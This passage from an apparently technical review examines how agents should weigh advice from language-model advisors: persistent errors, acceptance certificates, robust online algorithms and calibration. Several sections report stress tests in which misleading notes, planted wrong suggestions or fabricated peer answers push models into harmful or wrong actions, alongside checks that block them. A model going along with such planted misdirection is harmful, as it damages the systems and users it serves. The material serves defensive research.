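If simply repeating a question is of little use, the agent can try to change something the error depends on. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates what a user does in a follow-up message, such as asking again or objecting, from any answer the message contains. The table shows what happened to 81 wrong trivia answers that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had already repeated once.

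| Follow-up | Wrong answers corrected, out of 81 |
|---|---|
| Ask again, up to the fifth turn | 2 |
| Ask in a new chat | 0 |
| Let the model abstain | 0 |
| Say "I don't know" | 5 |
| State the right answer | 61 to 77, depending on the wording |

In two further tests on four models, every follow-up that contained no answer corrected fewer than 15% of such errors. Tran also found that simply objecting made right answers less stable and didn't correct wrong ones. These results are consistent with the improvement Saadat and Nemzer saw in Gemini 3 Pro, since a model can rework a mathematics problem but has no steps to redo when it recalls a fact it learned wrongly.

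The option to abstain corrected no errors, but it gave the agent some information. The model abstained on 94% of its persistent errors and on 62% of the right answers it had kept. At those rates, an advisor that is right 80% of the time would answer only 32% of questions, but 96% of those answers would be right. In the decision where a mistake loses 5, asking with the option to abstain would be worth 0.24, about five times as much as a plain repeat. These rates come from one small model and one set of questions, so an agent would have to measure its own advisor's rates first.

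New evidence usually corrects a persistent error if it contains the answer. When Tran gave models one sentence retrieved from a search index, sentences that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors, while those that didn't corrected at most 16% and, in the worst case, turned 70% of right answers into wrong ones. If an advisor is right 80% of the time and all its errors are persistent, a sentence without the answer would correct at most about 3 answers in 100 and could make 56 right answers wrong.

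The models often copied the answer they were given, and a plausible wrong answer also led them to abandon right ones. A corrected reply is therefore only as reliable as the source of the new evidence. For the coding agent, the library's current documentation or an error message is a better source than a web page that may be as outdated as the advisor. The agent also can't check whether a sentence contains the right answer without knowing the answer. Tran tested a filter that worked without access to the answer, and it repaired few errors.

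Faghih and colleagues let models vote over many wordings of a question and found that paraphrasing alone does little. Asking for a different method is a larger change. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates between written reasoning and a program that computes the answer, and can stop after two samples if both methods give the same answer. An arithmetic slip is unlikely to appear in both, but if the model has misread the question, both methods will probably start from the same misreading.

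Splitting the question helps when it turns one hard judgement into several easy ones. The results on Checkers Jumping suggest that a single hard step can cancel the benefit, so the agent should look for that step and get outside evidence for it.

Using another advisor is a stronger option, because persistent errors are often specific to one model. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a classifier on the second model's internal activity, and combined it with a classifier on the first model. Scores for detecting self-consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. In one test, even a 3-billion-parameter checker from another model family improved detection for a 7-billion-parameter model. The method requires reading the internal activity of both models, which companies that sell model access usually don't allow.

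People can also improve on a first guess by guessing again later and averaging the two. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people to estimate numerical facts, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, and then to guess again either immediately or three weeks later. The average was more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and one made three weeks later gave about a third. Even if the other person's errors were fully independent, these fractions would imply that the errors in a person's own two guesses have a correlation of about 0.90 when the second guess is immediate and 0.67 when it comes three weeks later.

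Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, got people to make second guesses that were less similar to their first, without having them wait in between. They asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, then to assume their estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy more than it did for people who just guessed twice.

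Neither technique carries over directly to language models. Averaging works on numbers because two guesses can fall on opposite sides of the truth, which is impossible when the answer is the name of a configuration option. Waiting helps people partly because they forget their first guess. Starting a new chat removes the first answer from the model's context at once, but doing so corrected none of the 81 errors in Tran's test. Waiting longer would make no difference unless the developer changed the model or gave it new information.

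### Reusing stored answers

An agent that meets the same question often can store the answer instead of buying it again. Shihab and colleagues derive when this pays. If a query has a chance η of producing an acceptable action, that action improves each decision by at least *g* − ε, and the agent uses it *m* times, the query is worth at least

η × *m* × (*g* − ε) − price

Here *g* is how far the fallback falls short of the best action, and ε is how far an accepted action may fall short. If the expected gain is 5 cents per use and a query costs 20 cents, the answer pays for itself after four uses. The formula assumes that the agent rejects failed advice at no extra loss and that its actions don't affect how often the question comes up.

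Reusing a stored answer also makes errors perfectly correlated across decisions, even if the advisor's errors vary from query to query, because a single mistake affects every decision that uses the answer. A test that isn't worth running for one decision may therefore be worth running for an answer the agent will use fifty times.

A stored answer can also become outdated. Suppose maintainers have a 1% chance each week of renaming the option for retries, and using an outdated name costs $10. After two weeks, the expected loss from one more use of the stored answer is about 20 cents, the price of a query. The simplest policy is to set a fixed expiry date from such a calculation, but this works only if a new answer would reflect the change. If the same model answers from the same training data, the agent will probably pay for the same outdated name. It should instead read the current documentation,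 or wait to ask until the developer has updated the model.

Shihab and colleagues' controller stores each answer with the advisor's version and the time. It stops using a stored answer if the suggested action fails the certificate, if the situation is too unlike those the predictor has learned from, or if a detector detects a change in the environment. They also tested a looser rule that uses a stored answer whenever the learner's estimates are fairly certain. Under that rule, the controller carried out every wrong suggestion, compared with 18% under the certificate. A learner's estimate of an action's value can be certain even when another action would be much better.

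The test of what to do with stored answers after a change was inconclusive. A learner trained in a simulated grid world, and the goal moved halfway through. The learner took 92 episodes to recover with no stored answers, 108 when stored answers expired after a fixed time, and 150 when the certificate was used to decide whether to keep them. But each version ran only five times, and the learners had used nearly all their queries before the goal moved, with between 1.0 and 1.6 left on average, so they could hardly have replaced their stored answers under any policy. A fair comparison would save some queries for after the change, as should an agent that expects its environment to change.

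## Deciding whether to follow the advice

Once the agent stops asking, it must either act on the answer it has or take its fallback action. If the advisor repeats its mistakes, the agent can't use repeated answers to decide between the two, so it needs evidence from another source.

### A certificate built from the agent's own estimates

Shihab and colleagues let their learner follow advice only if the recommended action passes a certificate. For every available action, the learner keeps a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *U* on the reward it could still earn by taking that action and then acting as well as possible. An action passes if

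*L*(advised action) ≥ highest *U* of any action − ε

Here ε (epsilon) is the largest loss the agent will accept. If the true values lie within the bounds, the proof takes three lines:

value of the best action ≤ highest *U* of any action (the bounds are valid)

highest *U* of any action ≤ *L*(advised action) + ε (the action passed)

*L*(advised action) + ε ≤ value of the advised action + ε (the bounds are valid)

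The advised action is therefore worth at most ε less than the best one.

Suppose the bounds are 0.50 to 0.70 for going left and 0.62 to 0.68 for going forward, and ε is 0.1. The highest upper bound is 0.70, so an action needs a lower bound of at least 0.60 to pass, and only going forward does. If the advisor recommends going left, the learner rejects the advice, even though left may be worth 0.70 and forward only 0.62. The certificate limits the loss from going forward to 0.08, but it doesn't identify the better action.

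Going left would fail the test even if every other action were plainly worse. The highest upper bound is always at least the action's own upper bound, so an action can pass only if its two bounds are within ε of each other. An agent could avoid this by comparing the action's lower bound only with the upper bounds of the other actions. The guarantee would still hold, because the agent loses nothing by choosing the advised action if it is the best one.

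Repeating the advice can't help an action pass. The bounds come from the rewards the learner has observed, and in the main experiments the learner treats an answer only as a suggestion. If the advisor recommends going left a hundred times, the bounds for left stay at 0.50 and 0.70 until the learner gathers more experience of its own.

An agent that treats answers as evidence loses this protection if it ignores error correlation. Suppose the agent has no opinion on a yes-or-no question, and a persistent advisor that is right 80% of the time gives the same answer five times. The odds that the answer is right are still 4 to 1. If the agent treated the five answers as independent, it would put the odds at 1,024 to 1, and its bounds could become narrow enough for it to certify a mistake.

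### What the certificate blocked and what it cost

Shihab and colleagues tested the certificate in the two BabyAI tasks by replacing half of the advisor's valid answers with plausible wrong actions. Without the certificate, the learner followed all the wrong advice. With it, the learner followed about 47% of the wrong advice and about 65% of the right advice. If half the advice is wrong, only about 58% of the advice it follows is right.

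This filtering lowered the learner's average reward by 0.022 ± 0.022 on GoToObj and by 0.026 ± 0.015 on GoToLocal, where learners typically earn about 0.1. Shihab and colleagues attribute the loss to the certificate rejecting correct advice. When they did not alter the advisor's answers, the certificate made no measurable difference to the reward.

Changing the tolerance, ε, didn't solve the problem. With half the answers corrupted on GoToObj, the learner followed none of the wrong advice when ε was 0.1, 47% when it was 0.25 and 72% when it was 0.5. When ε was 0.05, no action could pass, so the learner stopped asking. None of the settings produced a clear gain in reward. Even when all the advice was wrong, blocking more of it barely helped, which suggests that many of the blocked actions would have done little harm.

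Shihab and colleagues also tested the certificate on a simulated advisor with correlated errors. The share of advice that was both wrong and followed fell from 0.884 to 0.234, but the reward barely moved, from 0.361 to 0.368. The paper doesn't say what these shares are fractions of, but the reported 0.650 for correct rejections suggests they are fractions of all advice. If so, 88.4% of the advice was wrong and 11.6% was right. The learner followed 27.2% of all advice, so the certificate passed about 26% of the wrong advice and 33% of the right advice. It rejected most advice, right or wrong, and 86% of what the learner still followed was wrong.

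A simpler comparison may provide most of the benefit. When the learner in the earlier artificial problem followed a suggestion only if it looked at least as good as the fallback, it accepted unsafe advice 9.3% of the time. Adding the certificate reduced the rate only to 8.8%.

### Why ask, if the agent can check the answer?

An agent that can certify advice may not need it. This objection is nearly conclusive for Shihab and colleagues' certificate, which holds every action to the same threshold. If any action passes, the one with the highest lower bound also passes, and the agent could find that action by comparing its own bounds, without querying the advisor. The agent therefore doesn't need advice to obtain the guarantee, though advice can still point it to a better action among those that pass.

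The objection is weaker when checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product can be extremely hard. The coding agent faces a milder version of this gap. Suppose the library has 200 options, one of which sets the number of retries, and testing an option costs 5 cents. Testing them in random order would cost about $5 on average. If the agent instead pays 20 cents for advice that is right 80% of the time, tests the suggested option, and searches the rest only if it fails, the average cost falls to about $1.25.

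The agent gains because the advisor narrows the search. It learns whether the option works from the trial run, not from the advisor's word. If a trial cost a tenth of a cent, searching without advice would cost about 10 cents on average, half the price of the advice. With these numbers, asking for advice saves money only if a trial costs more than about a quarter of a cent.

A check also has to fail for different reasons than the advisor does. Suppose the advisor is right 80% of the time, and the agent's check passes every right answer and catches 90% of wrong ones. The answers that pass are then right 97.6% of the time. If the agent shares the advisor's false belief on half of the wrong answers and always passes those, the figure falls to 87.9%. If it shares the false belief on all of the wrong answers, the check catches none of them and the figure is 80%.

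A wrong answer can pass if the agent's bounds are wrong in the same direction. This can easily happen when the agent and the advisor are language models that learned from the same documents. The agent might write a test that checks whether the outdated option appears in the configuration, and the test would pass. A learning program can be affected in another way, because advice changes which situations it visits and therefore which of its estimates improve. In either case, the proof above fails because its assumption that the bounds contain the true values is false.

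### Evidence from outside

The agent can get better evidence from a source that doesn't depend on what it or the advisor believes. A trial run shows how the program behaves in the cases tried. To expose the renamed option, the trial has to make a network request fail and count the retries, because the program looks normal when every request succeeds. A formal proof can cover every case, but it establishes only the statement proved. If the advisor misread the problem and also wrote that statement, a valid proof will preserve the mistake. A measurement tests the world directly, but its result can become outdated.

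*Securing quantum error correction against misleading advice from AI agents* (Özgüler, 2026) presents a rule for accepting advice that accounts for the age of a measurement. In the paper's simulation, a language model suggests changes to how a quantum computer corrects its errors. Noise rotates the stored data slightly in one of two directions, and the direction determines which correction works. The computer's routine error records look the same for both directions, however long they are. In one case, the right correction reduces an error score from 0.132 to 0.0007, while the correction for the opposite direction raises it to 0.414.

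The missing information comes from a separate measurement on data prepared in a known state. A program outside the advisor's control works out the range of noise compatible with the measurement. Within this range, it finds the worst possible change in the error score if the computer adopted the proposal. It then adds an allowance for how far the noise could have drifted since the measurement, and accepts the proposal only if

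worst change at measurement + allowance for drift ≤ −0.001

A negative change is an improvement, so an accepted proposal must improve on the current correction by at least 0.001 under every condition consistent with the evidence. The table shows what happened to twelve proposals from a small language model in each of four situations.

| Situation | Proposals | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Honest note to the advisor | 12 helpful | 8 |
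| Misleading note to the advisor | 12 harmful | 0 |
| Delay before the change takes effect | 12 helpful | 0 |
| Noise reversed after the measurement | 12 harmful | 8 |

The rule blocked every harmful proposal caused by misleading advice, but it also rejected some helpful ones. It was this strict mostly because its limit on the effect of drift was loose, and a tighter limit allowed all twelve delayed proposals through. The guarantee depends on the rule's assumption that the noise changes slowly. In the last row, that assumption was false, and a genuine measurement supported harmful changes.

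The guarantee doesn't depend on the advisor's accuracy. It also doesn't weaken when the advisor makes many proposals from the same measurement, because the calculation covers all the permitted changes at once. An agent that tests each new suggestion separately has no such protection. If a test passes 5% of wrong answers at random and the agent tests 20 different wrong answers, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. An agent that keeps asking until something passes therefore needs a stricter test.

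Özgüler's results also support the objection that an agent able to check advice may not need it. A simple program that followed the evaluator's ranking of the possible corrections made at least as many improvements as the language model. There were only three choices, including keeping the current correction, so the evaluator could rank them all. The check also couldn't make a misled advisor useful. In a separate maintenance test, one model completed 12 of 18 helpful updates with honest notes and none with misleading ones.

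Özgüler compares a proposal with the current correction, while Shihab and colleagues compare it with the best available action. The difference matters when the learner's fallback is poor. If the fallback is worth between 0.30 and 0.40 and going left is worth between 0.50 and 0.70, going left is certain to be at least 0.10 better. The certificate would still reject going left because it might be far from the best action. An agent that wants to avoid making things worse should compare advice with its fallback.

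### Limiting the loss without checking the answer

Sometimes the agent can't check the advice before acting. Computer scientists who study algorithms with untrusted advice design strategies that do well if the advice is right and limit the damage if it is wrong. They measure a strategy by its competitive ratio, the worst-case ratio between its cost and the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the future. A strategy's consistency is this ratio when the advice is perfect, and its robustness is the ratio when the advice may be arbitrarily bad.

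The standard example is renting or buying skis. A skier who doesn't know how many days the trip will last can rent for $1 a day or buy for $*B*. An advisor predicts the number of days. If the skier buys at once when the prediction is at least *B* days and otherwise rents throughout, perfect advice gives the lowest possible cost. But if the advisor wrongly predicts a short trip, the rental bill has no limit.

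Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina solved this in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (2024), first published in 2018, by letting the prediction influence the purchase date without fully determining it. The skier chooses a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. If the advisor predicts at least *B* days, the skier buys at the start of day λ*B*, and otherwise at the start of day *B*/λ, rounding up in both cases. The cost is at most (1 + λ) times the lowest possible if the prediction is right, and at most (1 + 1/λ) times whatever the prediction.

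The table gives the worst ratios when skis cost $100.

| λ | Purchase day if the prediction is 100 days or more | Purchase day if it is shorter | Worst ratio, right advice | Worst ratio, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.49 | 2.99 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 500 | 1.19 | 5.99 |

If λ is 0.5 and the advisor correctly predicts a long trip, the skier pays $49 in rent and $100 for the skis, when buying at the start would have cost $100. If the advisor wrongly predicts a long trip and it ends on day 50, the skier has spent $149 when renting would have cost $50. If the advisor wrongly predicts a short trip, the skier pays $199 in rent before buying, for a total of $299 instead of $100.

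*Online Algorithms for Multi-shop Ski Rental with Machine Learned Advice* (2020) describes λ as a measure of trust, with 0 for full trust and 1 for none. An agent that knows how often the advisor is right can use that figure to set λ. If the advisor is right with probability *p*, the average ratio is at most

*p*(1 + λ) + (1 − *p*)(1 + 1/λ)

This is lowest when λ = √((1 − *p*)/*p*). For an advisor that is right 80% of the time, the best λ is 0.5, which gives 1.8, compared with 2 for ignoring the advice. Setting λ to 0.2 would give 2.16, which is worse by this measure than ignoring the advice. If the agent doesn't know *p* but faces many such decisions, *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions* (2022) shows that it can often learn a good λ as it goes.

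Choosing the purchase day partly at random improves both guarantees, on average over the random choices. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) gives the formulas for this version of the rule. With λ at 0.5 and skis at $100, the expected cost is at most 1.27 times the lowest possible if the advice is right and 2.58 times if it is wrong.

These guarantees hold for each decision separately, so they still hold when the advisor's errors are correlated. But if the advisor is wrong about a whole group of related decisions, the agent's cost may be nearly three times the lowest possible on every one of them.

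*Rényi-Ulam Games and Online Computation with Imperfect Advice* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2023) studies an agent that asks *k* yes-or-no questions, knowing that at most *H* answers are wrong but not which ones. It uses results on games in which a player tries to identify a number by questioning an opponent who may lie a limited number of times. With ten truthful answers, the player can narrow the number down to about 0.1% of its original range. If up to two of the ten answers may be lies, no strategy can guarantee a range narrower than 5.5% of the original, and a known strategy guarantees 14.5%.

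One application is selling an asset. Prices arrive one at a time, the seller must accept or reject each one immediately, and the highest possible price is 16 times the lowest. Without advice, the seller can guarantee at most a quarter of the highest price that appears. With ten answers from the advisor, at most two of them wrong, the seller can choose among six minimum prices and guarantee about 67% of the highest price that appears.

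This method doesn't assume that errors are independent, but it needs a valid limit on the number of errors. If the agent asks the same question five times and the advisor gets it wrong every time, those five errors exceed a limit of two. Angelopoulos and Kamali also show how to protect the agent when the limit is exceeded, though this protection makes the agent perform worse when the limit holds.

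### When to reject uncertified advice

Advice that fails a check, or that the agent can't check, may still be the best option available. If *p* is the chance that the advice is right, following it is better than the fallback on average when

*p* × gain if right > (1 − *p*) × loss if wrong

with gain and loss both measured from the fallback. In Özgüler's example, the right correction lowers the error score by 0.132 and the wrong one raises it by 0.282. Without the extra measurement, the agent should therefore reject advice unless it is right more than 68% of the time. It should be stricter if an attacker may influence the advisor, because the advisor's past accuracy no longer predicts whether its next proposal is right.

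The decision can also change depending on what happens if the agent abstains. In the earlier decision, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 5, acting on an answer that is right 80% of the time loses 0.2 on average, so abstaining is better if it loses nothing. But if abstaining loses 1, perhaps because a service stays down until the agent acts, the agent should follow the same uncertified advice.

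It also matters whether the agent can undo a mistake. If it can notice the failure and reverse the change before losing more than 0.5, following the advice earns 0.7 on average. The coding agent can try an option on a separate copy of the program and discard the result, but it can't recall an email or recover deleted data that had no backup. Small, reversible actions also produce the evidence needed to certify the next action. In BabyAI, the learner can usually correct a bad move by turning back, which may be why blocking wrong moves helped so little.

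An agent should therefore reject the advice when a mistake would be harmful and hard to reverse and the fallback is tolerable. An agent that applies the same advice to many decisions should be even stricter, because it might not survive fifty such losses even if it could survive one.

### How language-model agents respond to bad advice

Most language-model agents have no certificate, so they follow whatever advice seems convincing. Advice can do harm without being malicious. In *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025), one model advised a coding agent on how to work more efficiently. The agent solved 61.2% of its tasks without an advisor but only 52.6% with an untrained one, taking an average of 13.7 steps with that advisor. After the researchers trained the advisor on the results of its advice, the agent again solved 61.2%, taking an average of 14.4 steps.

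*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion to each task, such as "I think the issue is in" followed by the wrong file, and left the rest of the task unchanged. The agents could often have checked the suggestion. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved without and with the suggestion on two benchmarks, one of work in a computer terminal and one of software repair.

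| Model | Terminal tasks | Software repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.4 → 36.0 | 77.2 → 68.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.5 → 44.9 | 78.0 → 70.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.4 → 53.9 | 79.8 → 71.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.9 → 61.7 | 90.0 → 75.5 |
| GPT 5.5 | 76.5 → 58.0 | 80.5 → 64.0 |

Misleading suggestions lowered performance in all but one of 30 comparisons across six benchmarks and five models. Instructions warning the agents about them helped only partly. The size of the losses depends on the quality of the suggestions, which came from a model that knew the right answer. An ordinary mistaken advisor might be less persuasive.

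The terminal results are also a poor basis for ranking the models, because each Gemini model received suggestions it had written itself, while Claude and GPT received suggestions from Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model may find its own mistakes especially plausible, which would fit the evidence that errors are more correlated within a model than between models. On software repair, where Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote all the suggestions, the Gemini models lost less than Claude and GPT did.

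Agents also adopt wrong answers from other agents. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models by asking them questions, then asking again after telling them what other models had supposedly answered. The table shows how often a model replaced its own right answer with a wrong one attributed to other models. MMLU tests general knowledge and GPQA tests difficult science, both with multiple-choice questions. SimpleQA uses open-ended factual questions.

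| What the model heard | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one right peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers in agreement | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| The same four, with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to keep. But when four peers disagreed, models still abandoned 14.7% of the MMLU answers and 34.4% of the GPQA answers that they had kept when a single peer disagreed. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones, although models with more knowledge yielded less often on the multiple-choice questions.

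Whether an agent should give way to a group of peers depends on how correlated the peers' errors are. Suppose an agent and four peers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and all four peers contradict the agent. If everyone's errors are independent, the odds are 64 to 1 that the peers are right, and the agent should switch. If the four peers always give the same answer as each other, they count as one peer, and the odds are even.

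*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models tested conformed to their peers' answers, but that ten peers often had no more influence than five. This would be sensible if the peers' errors were highly correlated, though the experiment doesn't show that the models reasoned this way. The models also conformed much more readily to answers close to their own. An advisor could therefore lead an agent to a bad answer through a series of small, plausible changes.

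It is hard to make a model resist wrong peers without also making it ignore right ones. Hussain and Nielbo tested five ways of prompting models to resist, each requiring an immediate answer. Every method that clearly made models adopt fewer wrong answers also made them adopt fewer right ones. With the strongest published method, which asks the model to reflect, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers on MMLU but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. These methods change how much weight a model gives its peers but don't help it tell whether they are right.

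Working through the question step by step was the one exception. On the MMLU subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer, they kept more of their right answers (by 7.2 points) and accepted more corrections (by 9.6 points). On GPQA and SimpleQA, where their derivations were unreliable or the answer was a fact to recall, they again kept more right answers only by accepting fewer corrections. Reasoning is a useful check when it gives the agent evidence that doesn't come from its peers.

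At least one recent model seems able to judge how far to rely on others. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested seven models in scenarios with an imperfect partner. Each model made three decisions in a row and could learn from what the partner had done. GPT-5.6 Sol relied on the partner nearly optimally, while other models made systematic mistakes. The scenarios had explicit costs and defined how the partner produced its answers, but an agent consulting a real advisor usually has to estimate both.

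## Predicting when the advisor will be useful

An agent with a real advisor has to estimate in advance how much the advice will help. A predictor of usefulness is any signal, available before the agent acts, that helps predict whether advice will improve its decision. The main candidates are the advisor's stated confidence, its agreement with itself, its agreement with the agent, its checked record on similar questions, and a second model's judgement. The agent usually gets the advisor's confidence and the second model's judgement along with the answer, so these signals can help it decide whether to follow advice it has already received. A record of past answers can also help it decide whether to ask for advice.

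### The advisor's stated confidence

An agent can easily ask an advisor how sure it is, but the stated confidence can be well calibrated on average without showing which answers to trust. Suppose the advisor is right on 95% of questions about most programming libraries, but on only 20% of questions about the fifth of libraries that have changed. It would be perfectly calibrated if it claimed 80% confidence every time. Claiming 95% for the first group and 20% for the second would also be perfectly calibrated, and would let the agent tell when to ignore it.

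The Brier score distinguishes these two advisors. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The first advisor scores 0.16 and the second 0.07. An advisor that learned from old manuals may have no sign that they are out of date, and so claim 95% confidence for both groups. It would then score 0.18 and be overconfident about every changed library at once.

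*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score, where lower is better, to test the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 private questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guesses and reports honest confidence. For example, on questions with four options, a guesser that reports 25% confidence would score 0.19, while a model that is right 75% of the time but always claims certainty would score 0.25. Two models beat the human tester. Calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

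On some tasks, an advisor's stated confidence is no guide to whether its answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on the narrow task of guessing an author's age. For five of them, confidence either was unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence also differed greatly between models, so high confidence mostly indicated which model had answered. On this task, an agent that chose the more confident of two advisors would keep choosing the same one.

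Small models' stated confidence can be even less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result on a much harder task. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and stated a probability for each. An audit removed 13. On the remaining 87, the forecasts had a ranking score of 0.714, which is the chance that a problem the model settled had a higher forecast than one it did not. Guessing would score 0.5. The model had already discarded problems it thought it was unlikely to settle, so its forecasts covered a narrow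 range, which makes ranking harder. The ranking score does not measure calibration, since it would be the same if every forecast were 30 points too high.

An agent with access to a model's internals doesn't have to rely on the model's stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* found that the probabilities a model assigns to its words separate right from wrong answers better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) substantially reduced calibration error by reading a model's internal estimate of its own accuracy and steering its stated confidence to match. Tests by Tan and colleagues showed that both approaches are weaker against persistent errors. Steering can't correct an overconfident answer if the internal estimate is overconfident too.

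### The advisor's agreement with itself

Agreement among repeated answers measures how strongly an advisor favours one answer. Whether that answer is right depends on how the advisor's wrong answers are spread. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) describes this spread with a number *L*:

*L* = share of all answers that are wrong / share taken by the most common wrong answer

If wrong answers always divide equally between two alternatives, *L* is 2. No wrong answer can then make up more than half of all answers, so agreement above 50% proves that the most common answer is right. If they divide equally among three, agreement above a third is enough. In general, the threshold is 1/*L*. When an error is persistent, all the wrong answers are the same, so *L* is 1 and even unanimous agreement doesn't prove that the answer is right.

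In the paper, the estimated median *L* for questions where the most common answer was wrong was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, which corresponds to thresholds of 75% and 67%. Because these are medians, about half of the errors would need a higher threshold. The agent also can't calculate *L* for a new question, since it would have to know which answers were wrong.

Sampling the advisor more times gives a more precise estimate of its preference but doesn't show whether that preference is right. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compared agreement on wrong answers with the agreement that independent draws from fixed preferences would produce. Fixed preferences accounted for all of the agreement in five open-weight models on two benchmarks, but did not fully explain it in models from the GPT-4.1 family.

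The same problem affects numerical estimates, where an agent might treat a narrow spread as a sign of accuracy. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. A model's individual answers to a question varied almost independently around their average, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. But the average could be far from the truth, and collecting more estimates doesn't reduce that part of the error.

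### Agreement between the advisor and the agent

An agent that forms its own view first can record how often the advisor shares it, a cue that people also use. Suppose the agent is right with probability *a* and the advisor with probability *b* on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

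An agent that is right 70% of the time agrees with a 60% advisor on 54% of questions and with a 90% advisor on 66%. It could therefore estimate the advisor's accuracy from the agreement rate without checking any answers. But agreement is 50% with an advisor that guesses at random and only 70% with one that is never wrong, so after 100 questions the estimate would still have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. An agent that is right half the time learns nothing this way, since it agrees with every independent advisor on half of the questions.

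Error correlation adds a term to the formula:

2ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

If the errors of the advisor that is right 60% of the time have a correlation of only 0.27 with the agent's, the two agree on 66% of questions. Judged by agreement rate, that advisor looks the same as an independent one that is right 90% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5, the two agree on 76% of questions. An advisor that shares all the agent's errors agrees with it on every question but is right on only 70% of them.

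A very high agreement rate is a warning. If the agent is right 70% of the time, even a perfect advisor would agree with it on only 70% of questions. A long-run rate well above that means the two share errors, perhaps because some questions are hard for both. The agent has to know its own accuracy to apply this test.

Agreement between the agent and the advisor on a single question is also weaker evidence when their errors overlap. If the agent alone is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, an answer they share is right 78% of the time when the advisor's accuracy is 60%, and 95% of the time when it is 90%. If the advisor shares all the agent's errors, a shared answer is still right only 70% of the time.

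Advice that matches the agent's answer doesn't change a yes-or-no decision, so an agent that picks the advisor that agrees with it most often may pick the one least able to correct it. A better predictor of usefulness is how often the advisor is right when the two disagree, which the agent can learn only by checking some of those answers.

### A second model's judgement

A second model can judge the advisor's answer even when the agent has no view of its own. The second model's verdict is more informative the less its errors overlap with the advisor's. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) had 32 models label three sets of language questions. All 32 disagreed with the human label on 38 items in one set, 8 in another and 4 in the third, while independent judges with the same error rates would have done so on far fewer than one item per set. A majority vote beat the best single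 judge on only one of the three sets. The models could have made the same errors because the items were difficult, not because they shared a misconception, but an agent that relies on unanimity would be wrong either way.

Two models from different companies can confidently give the same wrong answer, so checking their confidence won't always reveal shared mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. In one comparison, the models chose the same wrong option on 12 questions, with average confidence of about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. The sample is too small to establish that they shared more errors than chance would produce.

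Different models' errors on numerical estimates are strongly correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* compares models' average errors on the same questions and reports a mean correlation of 0.83 across 105 pairs of models. A few questions with extreme answers inflate that figure, and measures that limit their influence give 0.64 to 0.67. At a correlation of 0.65, any number of such models combined would be worth no more than about 1.5 independent ones. Errors were not measurably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models.

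Persistent errors on factual questions seem to be more specific to one model, which is why Tan and colleagues built their cross-model probe. It combines the scores of the two classifiers mentioned earlier, one for each model:

combined score = (1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × second model's score

λ is the weight on the second model, chosen using a separate set of questions. The table shows how well different second models detected self-consistent errors by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on science questions. The first model's classifier scored 0.825 alone.

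| Second model | Best λ | Second model's classifier alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

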